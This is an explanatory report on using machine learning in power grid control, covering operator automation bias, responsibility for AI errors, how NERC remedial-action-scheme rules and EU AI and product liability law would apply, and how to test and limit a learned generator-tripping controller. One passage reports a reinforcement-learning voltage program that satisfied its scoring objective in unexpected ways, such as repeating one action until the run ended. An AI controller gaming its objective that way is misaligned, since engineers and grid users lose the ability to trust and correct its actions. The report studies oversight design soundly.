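A person who has enough time can still miss a mistake. "Automation bias" is the tendency to rely too much on automated advice and discount evidence against it. There is very little direct evidence on how strongly it affects grid operators. Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022) designed a suitable trial in *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*. A neural network recommended actions for one of operators' usual tasks, preparing for equipment failures. The researchers planned to measure trust, workload and performance, using changes in heart rate among other data, but they report on only one pilot participant. Viebahn and colleagues studied eight operators but did not include cases in which GridOptions gave poor advice.

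*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a better test from radiology. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system, but the researchers had chosen them. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

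| Experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. Some of the gap reflects the help that correct suggestions gave, since the table does not include mammograms rated without a suggestion. A control room would also not keep a system for long if it was wrong in 12 of 40 cases. But a tool that is almost always right could be harder to supervise, because the operator would see few errors to learn from.

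Pilots work under conditions closer to those of a control room. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), a study of AI support for pilots, included a scenario in which both the AI and the airline favored landing at Hanover, but heavy traffic made it a bad choice. One of eight pilots without AI chose Hanover without considering traffic. In the three groups with different versions of the AI, between three and six of eight did. The groups were too small to support firm conclusions. In one AI group, the risk of making this mistake was four times as high as without AI, but the 95% confidence interval for that ratio extended well below one.

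Other research suggests that professionals may do better than these results imply. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies but not in four others. All four tested experts on tasks that fitted their work, while many of the nine used paid online participants who had little reason to check the advice. The three of the nine that tested experts on realistic tasks found much weaker effects.

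*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the US Military Academy with the general public and found that both groups rejected correct AI advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. An operator can cause an overload by refusing a good recommendation as well as by accepting a bad one. The experiment did not test whether people overlook problems that the AI fails to mention, which is the main danger with a tool like Genie that sorts hundreds of requests.

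Grid operators are experts doing their own job, so the radiologists' figures probably overstate how often operators would accept bad advice. The figures are still a good reason to test operators with wrong recommendations before relying on their approval as a safeguard. Operators may also accept bad advice more often over time. *Towards an AI assistant for power grid operators* (2020) warned that persuasive recommendations could gradually erode operators' expertise, leaving them less able to cope when the tool failed.

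### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines could leave nobody responsible for the harm they cause. He held that it is fair to blame someone for a machine's behaviour only if they have enough control over it, which requires being able to predict what it will do. The maker of an ordinary machine can usually predict its behaviour, and is to blame if it fails even though the operator followed the manual. But a machine that keeps learning changes its behaviour after it leaves the factory. If neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do, neither has the control that blame requires. Matthias called this the responsibility gap, and thought society must either give up such machines or accept that the usual ways of assigning responsibility will not cover them.

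The argument is strongest for a tool that keeps learning while in use. A company that trains a model, freezes it and tests it for months still cannot predict every response, but it knows roughly how often the model is wrong and has chosen to use it with that knowledge. Khuhro reports that the OATI panel favoured using operators' feedback to guide development over continuously retraining a model on live grid data.

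Deborah Johnson, who writes on the ethics of technology, replied in 2015 that complex machines need not create a responsibility gap, because people decide how to design them, whether to use them and who must answer when they fail. People can also refuse a technology for which nobody will answer. The grid's rules are a practical example. A balancing authority must correct its ACE whether or not anyone could have predicted the error, and NERC can penalise the company without finding any individual at fault.

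This deals with correction and payment better than with explanation. A company can stop using a model that gave bad advice and pay a penalty without knowing why the model failed. But it may be unable to explain why the model recommended one line instead of another. Logs can show what data the model received, what it recommended and what the operator saw, but for a neural network they may not reveal a reason that an engineer could correct.

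### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, was more concerned that the wrong person would take the blame. In a 2019 paper she described the "moral crumple zone", named after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argued that in a highly automated system, a nearby person who had only limited control can take the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it.

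One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators took much of the blame although the control room's instruments had given misleading information about a stuck valve. Another is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in confusing conditions. They made serious mistakes, but because of the automation they had had little practice at doing this.

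The load dispatcher, who did not understand that the protection was off, would have been a better example of a crumple zone than FPL's engineer in Florida, who had real control. An operator who approves AI advice in four seconds would be in much the same position as the dispatcher, and a record would show who pressed the button and when.

Holding the company responsible reduces this problem but does not remove it. Even if a regulator penalises the company, the company can still tell the public, and perhaps its own disciplinary panel, that an operator approved the action. Elish's point also applies to the design of the job. If a company adds an approval step mainly so that it can say a human was in charge, it has made the operator responsible for something the operator cannot control.

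### What an operator needs in order to refuse

An operator's approval can still be a real decision. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven argued in 2018 that meaningful human control requires, among other things, that someone involved in designing or using a system understands what it can do and accepts responsibility for its effects. In a grid company, that person could be the engineer who tested the tool or the manager who decided which actions it may recommend, rather than the operator. For the operator to share that control, the company has to give them enough time, useful information and the authority to say no.

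A company can work out in advance how much time an operator will have to check each recommendation, as in the table above, and limit the tool to those that leave enough. It also has to consider how many recommendations the tool produces. An operator who needs 10 minutes to check one can check six an hour, with no time for other work. If the tool produces 20 an hour, the operator will approve most of them unchecked.

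An operator asked to approve a recommendation needs to know the evidence against it and the limits of the model behind it. GridOptions provides some of this by comparing several strategies. The operator also needs to know when the tool has changed. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* points out that a vendor's update can alter an AI model's behaviour without changing any item in the configuration records that NERC's standard CIP-010 requires. The operator may then trust the new version because of experience with the old one.

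Operators must be able to refuse AI advice in practice as well as on paper. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort. If an operator can approve with one click but must write a paragraph to refuse, the company has built the same bias into its software. The company could ask for a short reason for both approvals and refusals, or wait until the shift is over to ask for any.

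The company can then test whether operators use that authority by mixing known errors into the recommendations on a training simulator. The approval rate alone cannot show this, because operators who approve 99% of recommendations may have an excellent tool or may have stopped checking. If operators catch 18 of 20 planted errors when they have ten minutes for each recommendation, but only 5 of 20 when they have one minute, the company should not count the one-minute approvals as a safeguard.

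An operator who refuses the software's advice also takes a risk. If the line then overloads, the log will contain a recommendation that might have prevented it. The safest choice for the operator's career may therefore be to agree with the software every time. The company can reduce this pressure by promising not to discipline anyone for a reasonable refusal, much as it is already expected under TOP-001 to give operators the authority to act.

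## A machine-learning controller under the remedial action scheme rules

If an action must follow a fault within seconds, any check has to happen before the equipment enters service, as PRC-012-2 requires for remedial action schemes. The standard's examples all involve schemes with rules written by engineers, and the standard is awkward to apply to a neural network.

### A hypothetical controller and its closest relatives

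A hypothetical controller, owned by a transmission company, can trip any of twelve 300 MW generators. Its region has 200 faults a year. After each fault, a neural network receives voltages, power flows and generator speeds from across the region, and within a second it selects which generators to trip, if any. No system operator approves the selection. There are 4,096 possible selections, from tripping nothing to tripping all 3,600 MW.

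Engineers would probably train the network by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions on a simulated grid, a formula scores the results, and training adjusts the network to make high-scoring actions more likely. In *Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a program trained this way on a small test grid needed two actions to fix the voltages in its eighth practice run, but only one in its 5,000th.

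The closest real system is HADREC, an emergency control project that the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) ran from 2019 to 2022 with Google, the utility PacifiCorp and the software company V&R Energy. PNNL's final report, *High Performance Adaptive Deep-Reinforcement-Learning-based Real-time Emergency Control (HADREC)* (2023), describes tests on simulated networks with 2,000 and 20,000 connection points. The larger network was based on a real system.

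*Convergence of AI, Physics, Computing, and Control for Intelligent Power System Control* (Huang, 2023), by a former leader of the project, gives some of the results. The learned method of disconnecting customers scored better than a conventional rule in 99.7% of 56,000 simulated scenarios on a model of the Texas grid, and it disconnected 26% less demand on average. In a case that used PacifiCorp's data, HADREC tripped one 300 MW generator, while conventional protection tripped eight generators with a total output of about 1,000 MW.

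HADREC was not authorized to control real equipment. PNNL (2019) described the algorithm as decision support for grid operators, and the aim in the final report was still to supply system operators with actions. That report lists no follow-on funding.

*On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* (Diao, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes machine-learning software installed in November 2019 in the control centre of the grid company of Jiangsu province, China. Every five minutes the software calculated voltage settings for 12 generators around Zhangjiagang. Over six weeks it produced valid settings for 99.41% of 7,249 recorded grid states, which leaves about 43 failures, or about one a day. A pilot that would let such software switch equipment directly, in one small zone, was only then under way.

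One failure a day may be tolerable for voltage settings, because the next calculation comes five minutes later, but a large generator that trips by mistake may take hours to return to service.

### Does it detect "predetermined" conditions?

PRC-012-2 covers only remedial action schemes, which by NERC's definition detect predetermined conditions. The owner could meet this definition by putting an ordinary relay in front of the neural network. If the relay activates the network only after one of 40 listed lines trips, the controller is clearly a remedial action scheme, because engineers set the conditions in advance and training determined only the response.

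Suppose instead that the neural network monitors the whole grid continuously and trips generators whenever its output passes some threshold. Nobody has listed the conditions under which it will do this, so a reviewer has no specification to check. "Predetermined" more naturally means that somebody specified the conditions, though one could argue that it is enough to fix the network's parameters before it enters service, because that also fixes its response to any set of measurements.

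NERC's guidance could support either view. It allows schemes to respond to general grid conditions instead of particular failures, but says owners should identify those conditions. PNNL's *TRAST, Preventative Measures for Real-World Reliability*, which describes software for setting up these schemes, uses the phrase "abnormal or predetermined system conditions". That phrase would easily cover the network, but it is not the definition in force.

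The narrow reading is perverse because it would make a controller more likely to escape approval the less anyone knew about when it would act. This is a realistic danger, since the San Onofre scheme escaped review through a gap in a regional definition. The broader reading is therefore better, but a reliability coordinator might never get to apply it, because an owner that decides its controller is not a remedial action scheme will not submit it. The regional entity might first hear of the controller in an audit or after a blackout.

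### What the owner could submit as its logic

The owner has to give the coordinator the scheme's detection logic and the settings or parameters that control its operation. For a conventional scheme, this might be a few pages of diagrams. For the network, it is a file of numbers. Diao and colleagues list networks with 300 to 500 inputs, five outputs and at least two hidden layers of 64 units. One with 400 inputs and two hidden layers has about 30,000 adjustable numbers. An engineer could not tell from reading them which generators the network would trip, and FERC estimates 16 hours for a coordinator's review, or about two seconds per number.

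The file would probably satisfy the standard's wording, which doesn't require simple logic. NERC's notes allow for anything from a few wired relays to much more complex processing. But the coordinator also has to check that the logic connects the right actions to the right conditions, and it can ask for more information on any aspect of the scheme, so it could demand the training data, the scoring formula and every failed test. It would then have to decide how much testing is enough, because the standard doesn't specify an amount.

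The single-component tests, another part of the review, may be too easy to pass. A network that runs exactly as trained but selects the wrong generators has not obviously malfunctioned in the way a broken sensor has.

The coordinator's checklist also has a broader item on the effects of incorrect operation, which a careful reviewer could use to ask about bad selections. The worst selection here would remove 3,600 MW at once, more than the 2,750 MW loss that the Texas grid was meant to withstand.

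### Is retraining a functional modification?

A neural network trained on last year's grid gradually goes out of date. The Jiangsu engineers updated theirs twice a week. If every update counted as a functional modification and the coordinator took the full four months allowed for a review, the owner would have about 35 newer versions waiting by the end of the first review.

The standard settles some changes to the hypothetical controller but not the most important ones:

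| Change | Does it need a new approval? |
|---|---|
| Let the controller trip a thirteenth generator | Yes, because its possible actions change |
| Add measurements so that it can respond to the loss of a new line | Yes, because the conditions it monitors change |
| Replace its computer with one that does the same job | No |
| Lower the power flow at which it arms | No, if nothing else changes |
| Retrain it on newer data, with the same inputs and outputs | Not settled |
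| Retrain it to correct a wrong trip | Not settled |

An owner who wanted to avoid approval would argue that retraining, like lowering an arming level from 500 to 450 MW, changes only parameters and leaves the program, the measurements and the available actions the same. The coordinator could answer that the scheme's logic is the link between measurements and actions, and that in a neural network this link consists entirely of the parameters that retraining changes.

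The coordinator has the better argument. The effect of lowering the arming level to 450 MW is easy to predict, but the owner of a retrained network cannot list the faults to which it will now respond differently. For the same reason, the exemption for correcting existing errors in the logic should not cover retraining after a wrong trip, since the new version may handle that fault correctly but respond differently to many others. NERC's rule that only the proposed modification needs review would save little work, because retraining modifies the whole network.

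Huang describes a harder case, a version of HADREC that adapts to new grid conditions in about five minutes. The main neural network stays fixed, and the software recalculates only a small set of extra inputs called the context. An owner could reasonably call the context a setting, but changing it may change which generators the controller trips. The owner could ask the coordinator to approve the update method and a permitted range for the context, so that later updates stay within the approved design. Somebody would then have to test the neural network across that whole range.

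### When the design is a training objective

Suppose the coordinator approves the controller, and after a fault it trips five generators when two would have been enough. The owner must analyse the event and determine whether the scheme "responded as designed". For a relay set to trip at 8,000 amps, an engineer can answer this by comparing the current with the setting. For the machine-learning controller, the engineers specified only a scoring formula and training produced the response, so the owner has no specified response to this fault to compare it with.

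A technician can feed the recorded measurements into a saved copy of the network and confirm that it selects the same five generators. This proves that the computer ran the approved network, and in that narrow sense the controller responded as designed. An engineer can also check whether the selection scored well, but a high score may only reflect a poor formula. If the formula penalized lost generation too lightly, tripping five generators might score better than any other available option and still be a mistake.

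A program trained to control voltage can meet its objective in a way that engineers may not expect. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Electric Transmission Voltage Control* (2020) re-examines an earlier experiment in which the program had learned two fixed sets of voltage settings that worked in every scenario. Sometimes it repeated one action until the run ended. This was good enough for the test network, but it did not show that the program could respond to conditions in which neither set would work.

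The owner would have to correct the five-generator trip however it interpreted the word "designed". The analysis must also cover any unintended or adverse effects, and the needless loss of 900 MW is surely one. The owner would have to report a deficiency and submit a corrective plan. It could retrain the network until a replay of the event produced two trips, but it could not identify a faulty rule or promise that the network would now respond correctly to similar faults.

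A written performance specification would give "as designed" a meaning that an engineer could test. In its original submission, the owner could state that the controller will trip a generator only if a line has opened, and will keep the grid stable in every listed case. The specification would also improve the functional tests, because without one the only expected result may be whatever the saved copy produces. The standard allows a coordinator to ask for a specification but does not require it to.

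### What a clean test record can support

Since nobody can read the network's logic, the owner would have to rely heavily on simulation. Suppose it simulates 3,000 faults, and the controller never trips a generator that it should have left running or leaves one running that it should have tripped. This does not prove that the rate of wrong actions is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of a clean record in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

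(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

For 3,000 tests, the upper bound on the rate of wrong actions is about 1 in 1,000 faults. With 200 faults a year, the owner cannot rule out an average of one wrong action every five years.

| Clean tests | 95% upper bound on the rate | Wrong actions a year that remain possible |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 11.7% | 23 |
| 200 | 1.5% | 3 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2 |
| 60,000 | 0.005% | 0.01 |

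The first row matches a result in *Federated Physics-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Distributed Stability Control in Smart Grids* (2026), where a learned controller stabilised a simulated 39-bus network in all 24 trials. The result is encouraging for research, but a company could not vouch for much based on it. The trials covered only eight different faults, five of which had appeared in the controller's training.

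The formula requires independent tests, but simulations are often not fully independent. HADREC's 56,000 scenarios combined 200 operating conditions with 280 fault locations. If errors depend mainly on the operating condition, the scenarios are equivalent to closer to 200 independent tests than 56,000. Even a perfect test record then could not rule out up to three wrong actions a year in the hypothetical region.

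An owner can also weaken its own evidence by reusing tests after retraining the controller. Suppose the controller makes one mistake in the first 3,000 tests, and the owner retrains it on that fault and runs the same 3,000 again. Passing all of them the second time shows little, because the owner has now fitted the network to the test. The owner needs to test the controller on 3,000 new faults after every retraining.

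If its tests are sound, the owner can vouch for how often the controller will act wrongly on faults like those the owner simulated, but not for how it will respond to any particular fault outside those simulations. Nor can the owner explain why the controller will be right.

### Faults that nobody simulated

The tests also have to represent the faults that will really occur. All 3,000 simulations use the same model of the grid, so a mistake in the model affects every one of them. Before the Blue Cut fire, planners' models did not show that inverters would misread the frequency and trip. A controller trained and tested on those models could have passed every test and still been unprepared for a sudden loss of solar output.

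A few faults in conditions that the simulations do not cover can push the number of wrong actions above the bound from the tests. If 2% of real faults, or four a year, happen in such conditions and the controller is wrong in a quarter of them, that adds one wrong action a year, five times the bound. More simulations of familiar faults would not reduce that number.

Learned controllers have had trouble outside familiar conditions. *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (2021) found that they struggled to adapt when power lines were disconnected, and tried to improve them by training them against a program that disconnected lines. *RL2Grid* (2025), a set of standard tests built with European grid operators, still reported that existing methods struggled with uncertainty and hard physical limits. Newer methods may do much better, but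 an owner would still have to guess how often the real grid will enter conditions that the tests didn't cover.

### Four ways to limit the risk

The simplest remedy is for the owner to install the approved version of the neural network, block further training, and obtain a new approval before replacing it. The owner must be able to prove which version is running. If it installs an unapproved one, it must correct that and may pay a penalty. The coordinator faces the same consequences if it fails to review a new version on time. Ampyx Cyber lists data sources and permissions among the things that can change an AI tool's behaviour, so the owner would have to control those too.

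Freezing the network makes it clear which controller the coordinator approved, but not how it would respond in conditions nobody tested. The frozen network also becomes outdated, and the planning coordinator has to re-evaluate it only every five years. An owner would have to choose between keeping an old network and getting a new one approved, and the slower the review, the more attractive it is to keep the old one.

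A rule-based limit on the outputs does more to make testing practical. Suppose a separate, conventional device lets the controller trip at most two generators, and only after a relay confirms that a line has opened. The number of possible trips falls from 4,095 to 78. Engineers can simulate each one under 100 operating conditions in 7,800 runs. They can check the effect of every possible trip in those conditions without knowing how the network selects it.

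The owner is responsible for designing and testing the limit, and the coordinator can review it like any other logic. If the controller trips three generators, the limit has failed, and the owner knows what to repair. But the controller could still choose the wrong two generators or trip none, and the limit would stop it from tripping a third when a severe fault required it. The owner therefore needs a conventional backup, and engineers have to study how the backup and the controller work together. HADREC's developers built a hybrid that switches between learned and rule-based control, but the switching method also needs a review.

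The limit also has to be kept out of training. Huang's team built performance requirements into one version of its network as a "trainable" restriction on actions. This made the network more robust, but a reviewer cannot treat a restriction as fixed if training can alter it.

Some developers simulate each action's effect on the grid before anyone carries it out. *Perspectives on Soft Actor–Critic (SAC)-Aided Operational Control Strategies for Modern Power Systems* (2025) describes this check for voltages and line flows in East China. The method suits decisions made every few minutes. But the simulation calculates the state the grid settles into, so it cannot show whether generators will stay in step during the first seconds after a fault.

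The owner could instead use the controller only where its worst action is tolerable, for example by connecting it to two generators whose loss the grid can easily withstand, and ask for a limited-impact designation. The owner then answers for the studies supporting that request, the reliability coordinator answers for reviewing it, and the planning coordinator answers for checking every five years that the designation still fits.

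A controller may do the most harm by failing to act. If the grid would collapse without the controller's action, the scheme does not qualify for the limited-impact designation, however small its generators are. A scheme that qualifies can still overload a local line or cost a power station a day's sales, yet the designation excuses its owner from the single-component tests. Relying on the designation also rules out using a learned controller in region-wide emergencies, where it would be most useful.

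The last option is a trial in which the network has no control authority. It receives live measurements and records what it would have done, while a conventional scheme protects the grid. The owner still has to explain and correct any wrong action by the conventional scheme. Because the network takes no corrective action, PRC-012-2 would not seem to require its approval yet. The trial would need separate equipment. Fan, Barrett and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive RAS/SPS System Settings for Improving Grid Reliability and Asset Utilization*, found no way to test a scheme online at the Jim Bridger power station in Wyoming without a second, standalone scheme.

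Real faults are better evidence than simulated ones, but they accumulate slowly. A year without a wrong action provides 200 tests and still leaves a rate of three wrong actions a year possible. Reaching 3,000 tests would take 15 years, and the owner would have to start again if it retrained the network in that time. The record would also show only which actions the network selected. Engineers would have to simulate the effects of those actions, because the real grid would have followed the conventional scheme.

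An owner could sensibly use the trial to find unexpected behavior, then put the neural network into service with its weights frozen and its output limited. The output limit matters most of these measures because it still works when the network responds in a way nobody has seen before.

### Conventional schemes have gaps too

Supporters of learned control can fairly object that nobody fully studies conventional schemes either. San Onofre's scheme is the obvious example, but Jim Bridger's is more typical because its owner and engineers took it seriously. It distinguishes more than 600 grid states and 38 kinds of failure, for at least 22,800 combinations. Engineers had set its coefficients from experience and by manual tuning, and the owner found in a technical review that unnecessary trips were expensive.

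Fan and colleagues tried to study it more thoroughly. They generated 11,670 grid conditions and chose 295 as starting points for series of simulations, but only 116 series were ready to run. Some of the others failed because the industry's equipment models were inaccurate or out of date. Fan and colleagues also noted that no standard existed for validating such schemes. PRC-012-2, which took effect later, sets no minimum number of simulations.

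This is a good argument against demanding perfection from a neural network, but the two kinds of scheme still differ. An engineer can work out from the Jim Bridger logic what the scheme will do in any of the 22,800 combinations, even if the grid's reaction is uncertain. With a neural network, the engineer has to test what the scheme will do as well as how the grid will react. A conventional scheme that trips a generator at 8,000 amps will also trip it at 8,001, but an engineer would have to check that a neural network does the same.

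Readable logic is useful only if somebody studies its effects. Edison could have described the San Onofre rule in one sentence, yet it had never studied how the rule would affect the grid. A coordinator might make the grid less safe by approving a poorly studied conventional scheme and rejecting a well-tested neural network whose actions are strictly limited. A conventional scheme can also have serious consequences when it works, as the eight generators in the PacifiCorp case suggest.

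Fan and colleagues avoided much of the problem by using machine learning to calculate new coefficients for the formula that sets the Jim Bridger arming levels, rather than to run the scheme. With so few usable simulations, ordinary linear regression worked better than a neural network. Engineers can read the resulting formula and test it before use. But because a change to the arming levels alone needs no approval, an owner could apparently install newly learned coefficients every week without asking the coordinator.

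## AI and product liability law: duties of makers and users

NERC has no power over a company that only sells software to a utility, so in North America the maker of a faulty machine-learning tool answers mainly to its customer, under their contract. In the European Union, the AI Act places duties on both the makers of certain tools and the utilities that use them, and regulators can fine either. The EU's new Product Liability Directive also lets people who suffer injury or property damage claim compensation from the maker. Neither law does much to compensate a factory for a day's lost production.

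### When a grid tool counts as high-risk

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. The annex that lists these systems includes AI meant for use as a safety component in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity.

The EU changed its definition of a safety component in July 2026 because the old one could have covered too many tools. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, a component qualifies if it is meant to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. A tool used only to improve efficiency or convenience does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

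A neural network that trips generators to stop the grid collapsing would almost certainly qualify. Tools that only advise or forecast are harder to classify. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives draft examples for electricity:

| What the AI tool does | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load distribution, stability or shutdowns | Yes |
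| Detects anomalies in grid data for an operator to check | No |
| Warns the control room of a likely outage | No |
| Forecasts demand | No |
| Forecasts grid imbalances, for example every 15 minutes | No |

The first two rows describe almost the same tool. The Commission's reasoning on outage warnings is also weak. It argues that a false warning does not cause an outage, but the greater danger is that the tool will miss an outage once operators have stopped looking for themselves. On imbalance forecasts, the Commission accepts that a malfunction could affect grid stability but sees no direct link to harm.

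These examples come from the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), which it published in May, before the new definition. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

*Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, says the drafts set a further condition for high-risk status. The utility must be a "critical entity", meaning that its government has designated it as essential. The same software could therefore be high-risk at one utility and not at its neighbour. A utility doesn't have to tell the vendor about its designation, but it can demand compliance with the high-risk rules in its purchase documents.

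### What the maker and the utility must each do

In the Act's terms, the maker is the "provider" and the utility is the "deployer". Their main duties for a high-risk tool are:

| Task | Maker | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Managing risk | Identify and reduce risks throughout the tool's life | Follow the instructions; suspend use if the tool presents a risk |
| Data and testing | Use suitable training data; test against thresholds set beforehand | Supply relevant, representative input data where it controls them |
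| Human oversight | Design the tool so that people can monitor and stop it | Assign trained people with the authority to do so |
| Records | Keep technical documentation for ten years; build in automatic logging | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Serious incidents | Report to the regulator, investigate and correct | Tell the maker immediately, then the regulator |

The duty to set test thresholds beforehand would help determine how much testing a learned controller needs, which PRC-012-2 leaves open. But the Act doesn't give a number, and the makers of electricity tools assess their own compliance. Unlike remedial action schemes, these tools need no outside approval before use.

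The reporting deadline depends on the damage. The maker has two days to report a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure. A six-hour blackout is serious, but a maker could argue that it was not irreversible. If that argument succeeded, the maker would generally have 15 days to report the blackout if it seriously harmed people or property, and otherwise might not have to report it.

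Six months is also a short time to keep logs, because a person has three years to bring a product liability claim, starting when they knew or should have known about the damage, the defect and who was liable. By the time they sue, the utility may have lawfully deleted the best evidence.

Under the EU AI Act, regulators can fine the maker or the user up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies. None of that money goes to people who lost power. They can complain to a regulator, but the Act gives them no right to compensation. It gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions made with high-risk AI, but not of decisions made with critical infrastructure tools.

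### When the utility takes over the maker's duties

A utility that builds its own high-risk tool is the provider. A utility that buys one becomes the provider if it puts its name on the tool or substantially modifies it. It also becomes the provider if it turns an ordinary tool into a high-risk one, for example by using a demand forecaster to decide which neighbourhoods to disconnect in an emergency.

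A modification is substantial if the maker did not plan for it in the original assessment and it changes the tool's purpose or affects its compliance with the Act. The maker of a tool that keeps learning can describe permitted changes in advance. For example, if the vendor's assessment allows monthly retraining on the utility's data, provided the new version passes a fixed set of tests, the utility can do that retraining without becoming the provider. If the utility retrains the tool to control generators that the assessment didn't cover, it probably takes over the vendor's duties.

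This is a better answer to retraining than PRC-012-2 gives, but it relies on the vendor to choose sensible limits.

A utility that becomes the provider needs information that only the original maker has. In 2026, the European Union therefore expanded the maker's duty to help. Where relevant, the maker must hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the tool can fail, and give access for testing. Regulators can fine a maker that refuses.

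A maker does not have this duty if it has clearly specified that customers must not change its tool into a high-risk one. A vendor of forecasting software can do that with one sentence in its terms. A utility that makes the change anyway would have to document and test a product whose inner workings it cannot see.

### The dates after the 2026 changes

The duties for high-risk electricity tools were due to start on 2 August 2026 but now start on 2 December 2027. For AI that is high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a lift, they start on 2 August 2028.

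The EU postponed the duties partly because the technical standards were late. A maker that follows these standards can presume it meets the corresponding requirements of the Act. According to the updated timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard, on quality management, by October 2026.

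Tools already on the market are exempt for much longer. If a vendor lawfully sells the first copy of a controller in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design in 2030 without meeting the high-risk rules, and utilities can use it without the matching duties. The exemption ends if the design changes significantly. Tools intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed, so a state-owned grid company would need to know whether it counts as a public authority.

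Vendors therefore have a reason to release products before the deadline and then avoid changing the design. That is a poor incentive for machine-learning tools, which need regular updates. The amendment also doesn't make clear whether retraining alone is a significant change in design.

### Who can claim from the maker

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers software as well as physical goods. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 changed the date from 9 December, which had left products launched that day under neither the old directive nor the new one. Each member state must write the rules into its own law.

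A claimant need only prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, not that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. If a product is meant to prevent damage, as a protective controller is, a court must also consider any failure to prevent it.

Only individuals, not companies, have this right, though their insurers can take over a claim. They do not need a contract with the maker. The right covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and the loss of private data. It also covers financial losses that follow from that damage, such as wages lost because of an injury. An employee who loses a day's pay only because the office had no power has no claim under the directive.

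The directive does not cover damage to property used only for professional purposes. A family could claim for food that spoiled in its freezer, but a baker could not claim for the contents of the bakery's freezer. The directive would still cover a laptop used for both work and private life.

The directive does not cover a utility's own losses, because the utility is a company, its transformers are professional property, and lost revenue is not one of the listed kinds of damage. The exclusion is defensible because a utility can bargain with its vendor and buy insurance, while a household has no say in which software the utility buys.

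Spoiled food less clearly counts as damage caused by defective software, because a blackout comes between the two. In a similar case in 1964, decided under ordinary negligence law, Germany's Federal Court of Justice allowed a poultry farmer to claim for eggs that spoiled in an electric incubator after workers felling a tree brought down a power line. German courts have generally refused to compensate factories that only lost production when someone cut a cable.

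The utility can also count as a manufacturer, because the directive treats electricity as a product. In 2022 the Court of Justice ruled under the old directive that Enedis, which runs most of France's local networks, was a producer of electricity because it changed the voltage before delivery. If a surge destroys a family's refrigerator when power returns after an outage, the family may therefore have a claim against the utility. A claim that the outage itself was defective electricity is harder to make, because the utility delivered no electricity during it.

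### Updates and proof

A maker can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it sold the product. It loses this defence if the defect came from a software update under its control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. A vendor that can still send updates to a utility therefore remains responsible for much of what happens after the sale. If the utility refuses a safety update, the vendor could argue that the missing update was no longer under its control.

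A household is unlikely to be able to find an error in a neural network without help. If its claim is plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence and must presume that the product was defective if the maker refuses. The court must also presume a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement, possibly one in the AI Act, that was meant to prevent the kind of damage the household suffered.

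In technically complex cases, the court must presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely but would still face excessive difficulty proving it after disclosure. The court can presume the causal link on the same basis. The maker can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

The maker can also escape liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, unless the member state has removed this defence. A vendor's argument that nobody can predict every response of a neural network should fail if a known testing method would have revealed the mistake, even if the vendor never used that method.

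A maker's liability to an injured person stays the same even if someone else contributed to the damage. If a system operator approved bad advice from the software, the vendor would still owe the full amount, though national law might let it recover part from the utility. The vendor could argue that its tool was safe as long as operators checked the advice, but evidence that people often fail to notice when advice is wrong weakens that argument.

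A utility that substantially modifies a tool outside the maker's control and then puts it into service counts as a manufacturer under the directive. It can avoid liability by proving that the defect lay in a part it did not modify. This would be hard to prove if the utility had retrained a neural network, because retraining can change every parameter.

The EU had planned a separate law for claims based on fault. The AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022, would have helped victims, including businesses, get evidence about high-risk AI and, in some cases, let courts presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and later did so. A factory that wants compensation must therefore rely on its contracts and on national law, which varies widely.

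### One outage and a capped contract

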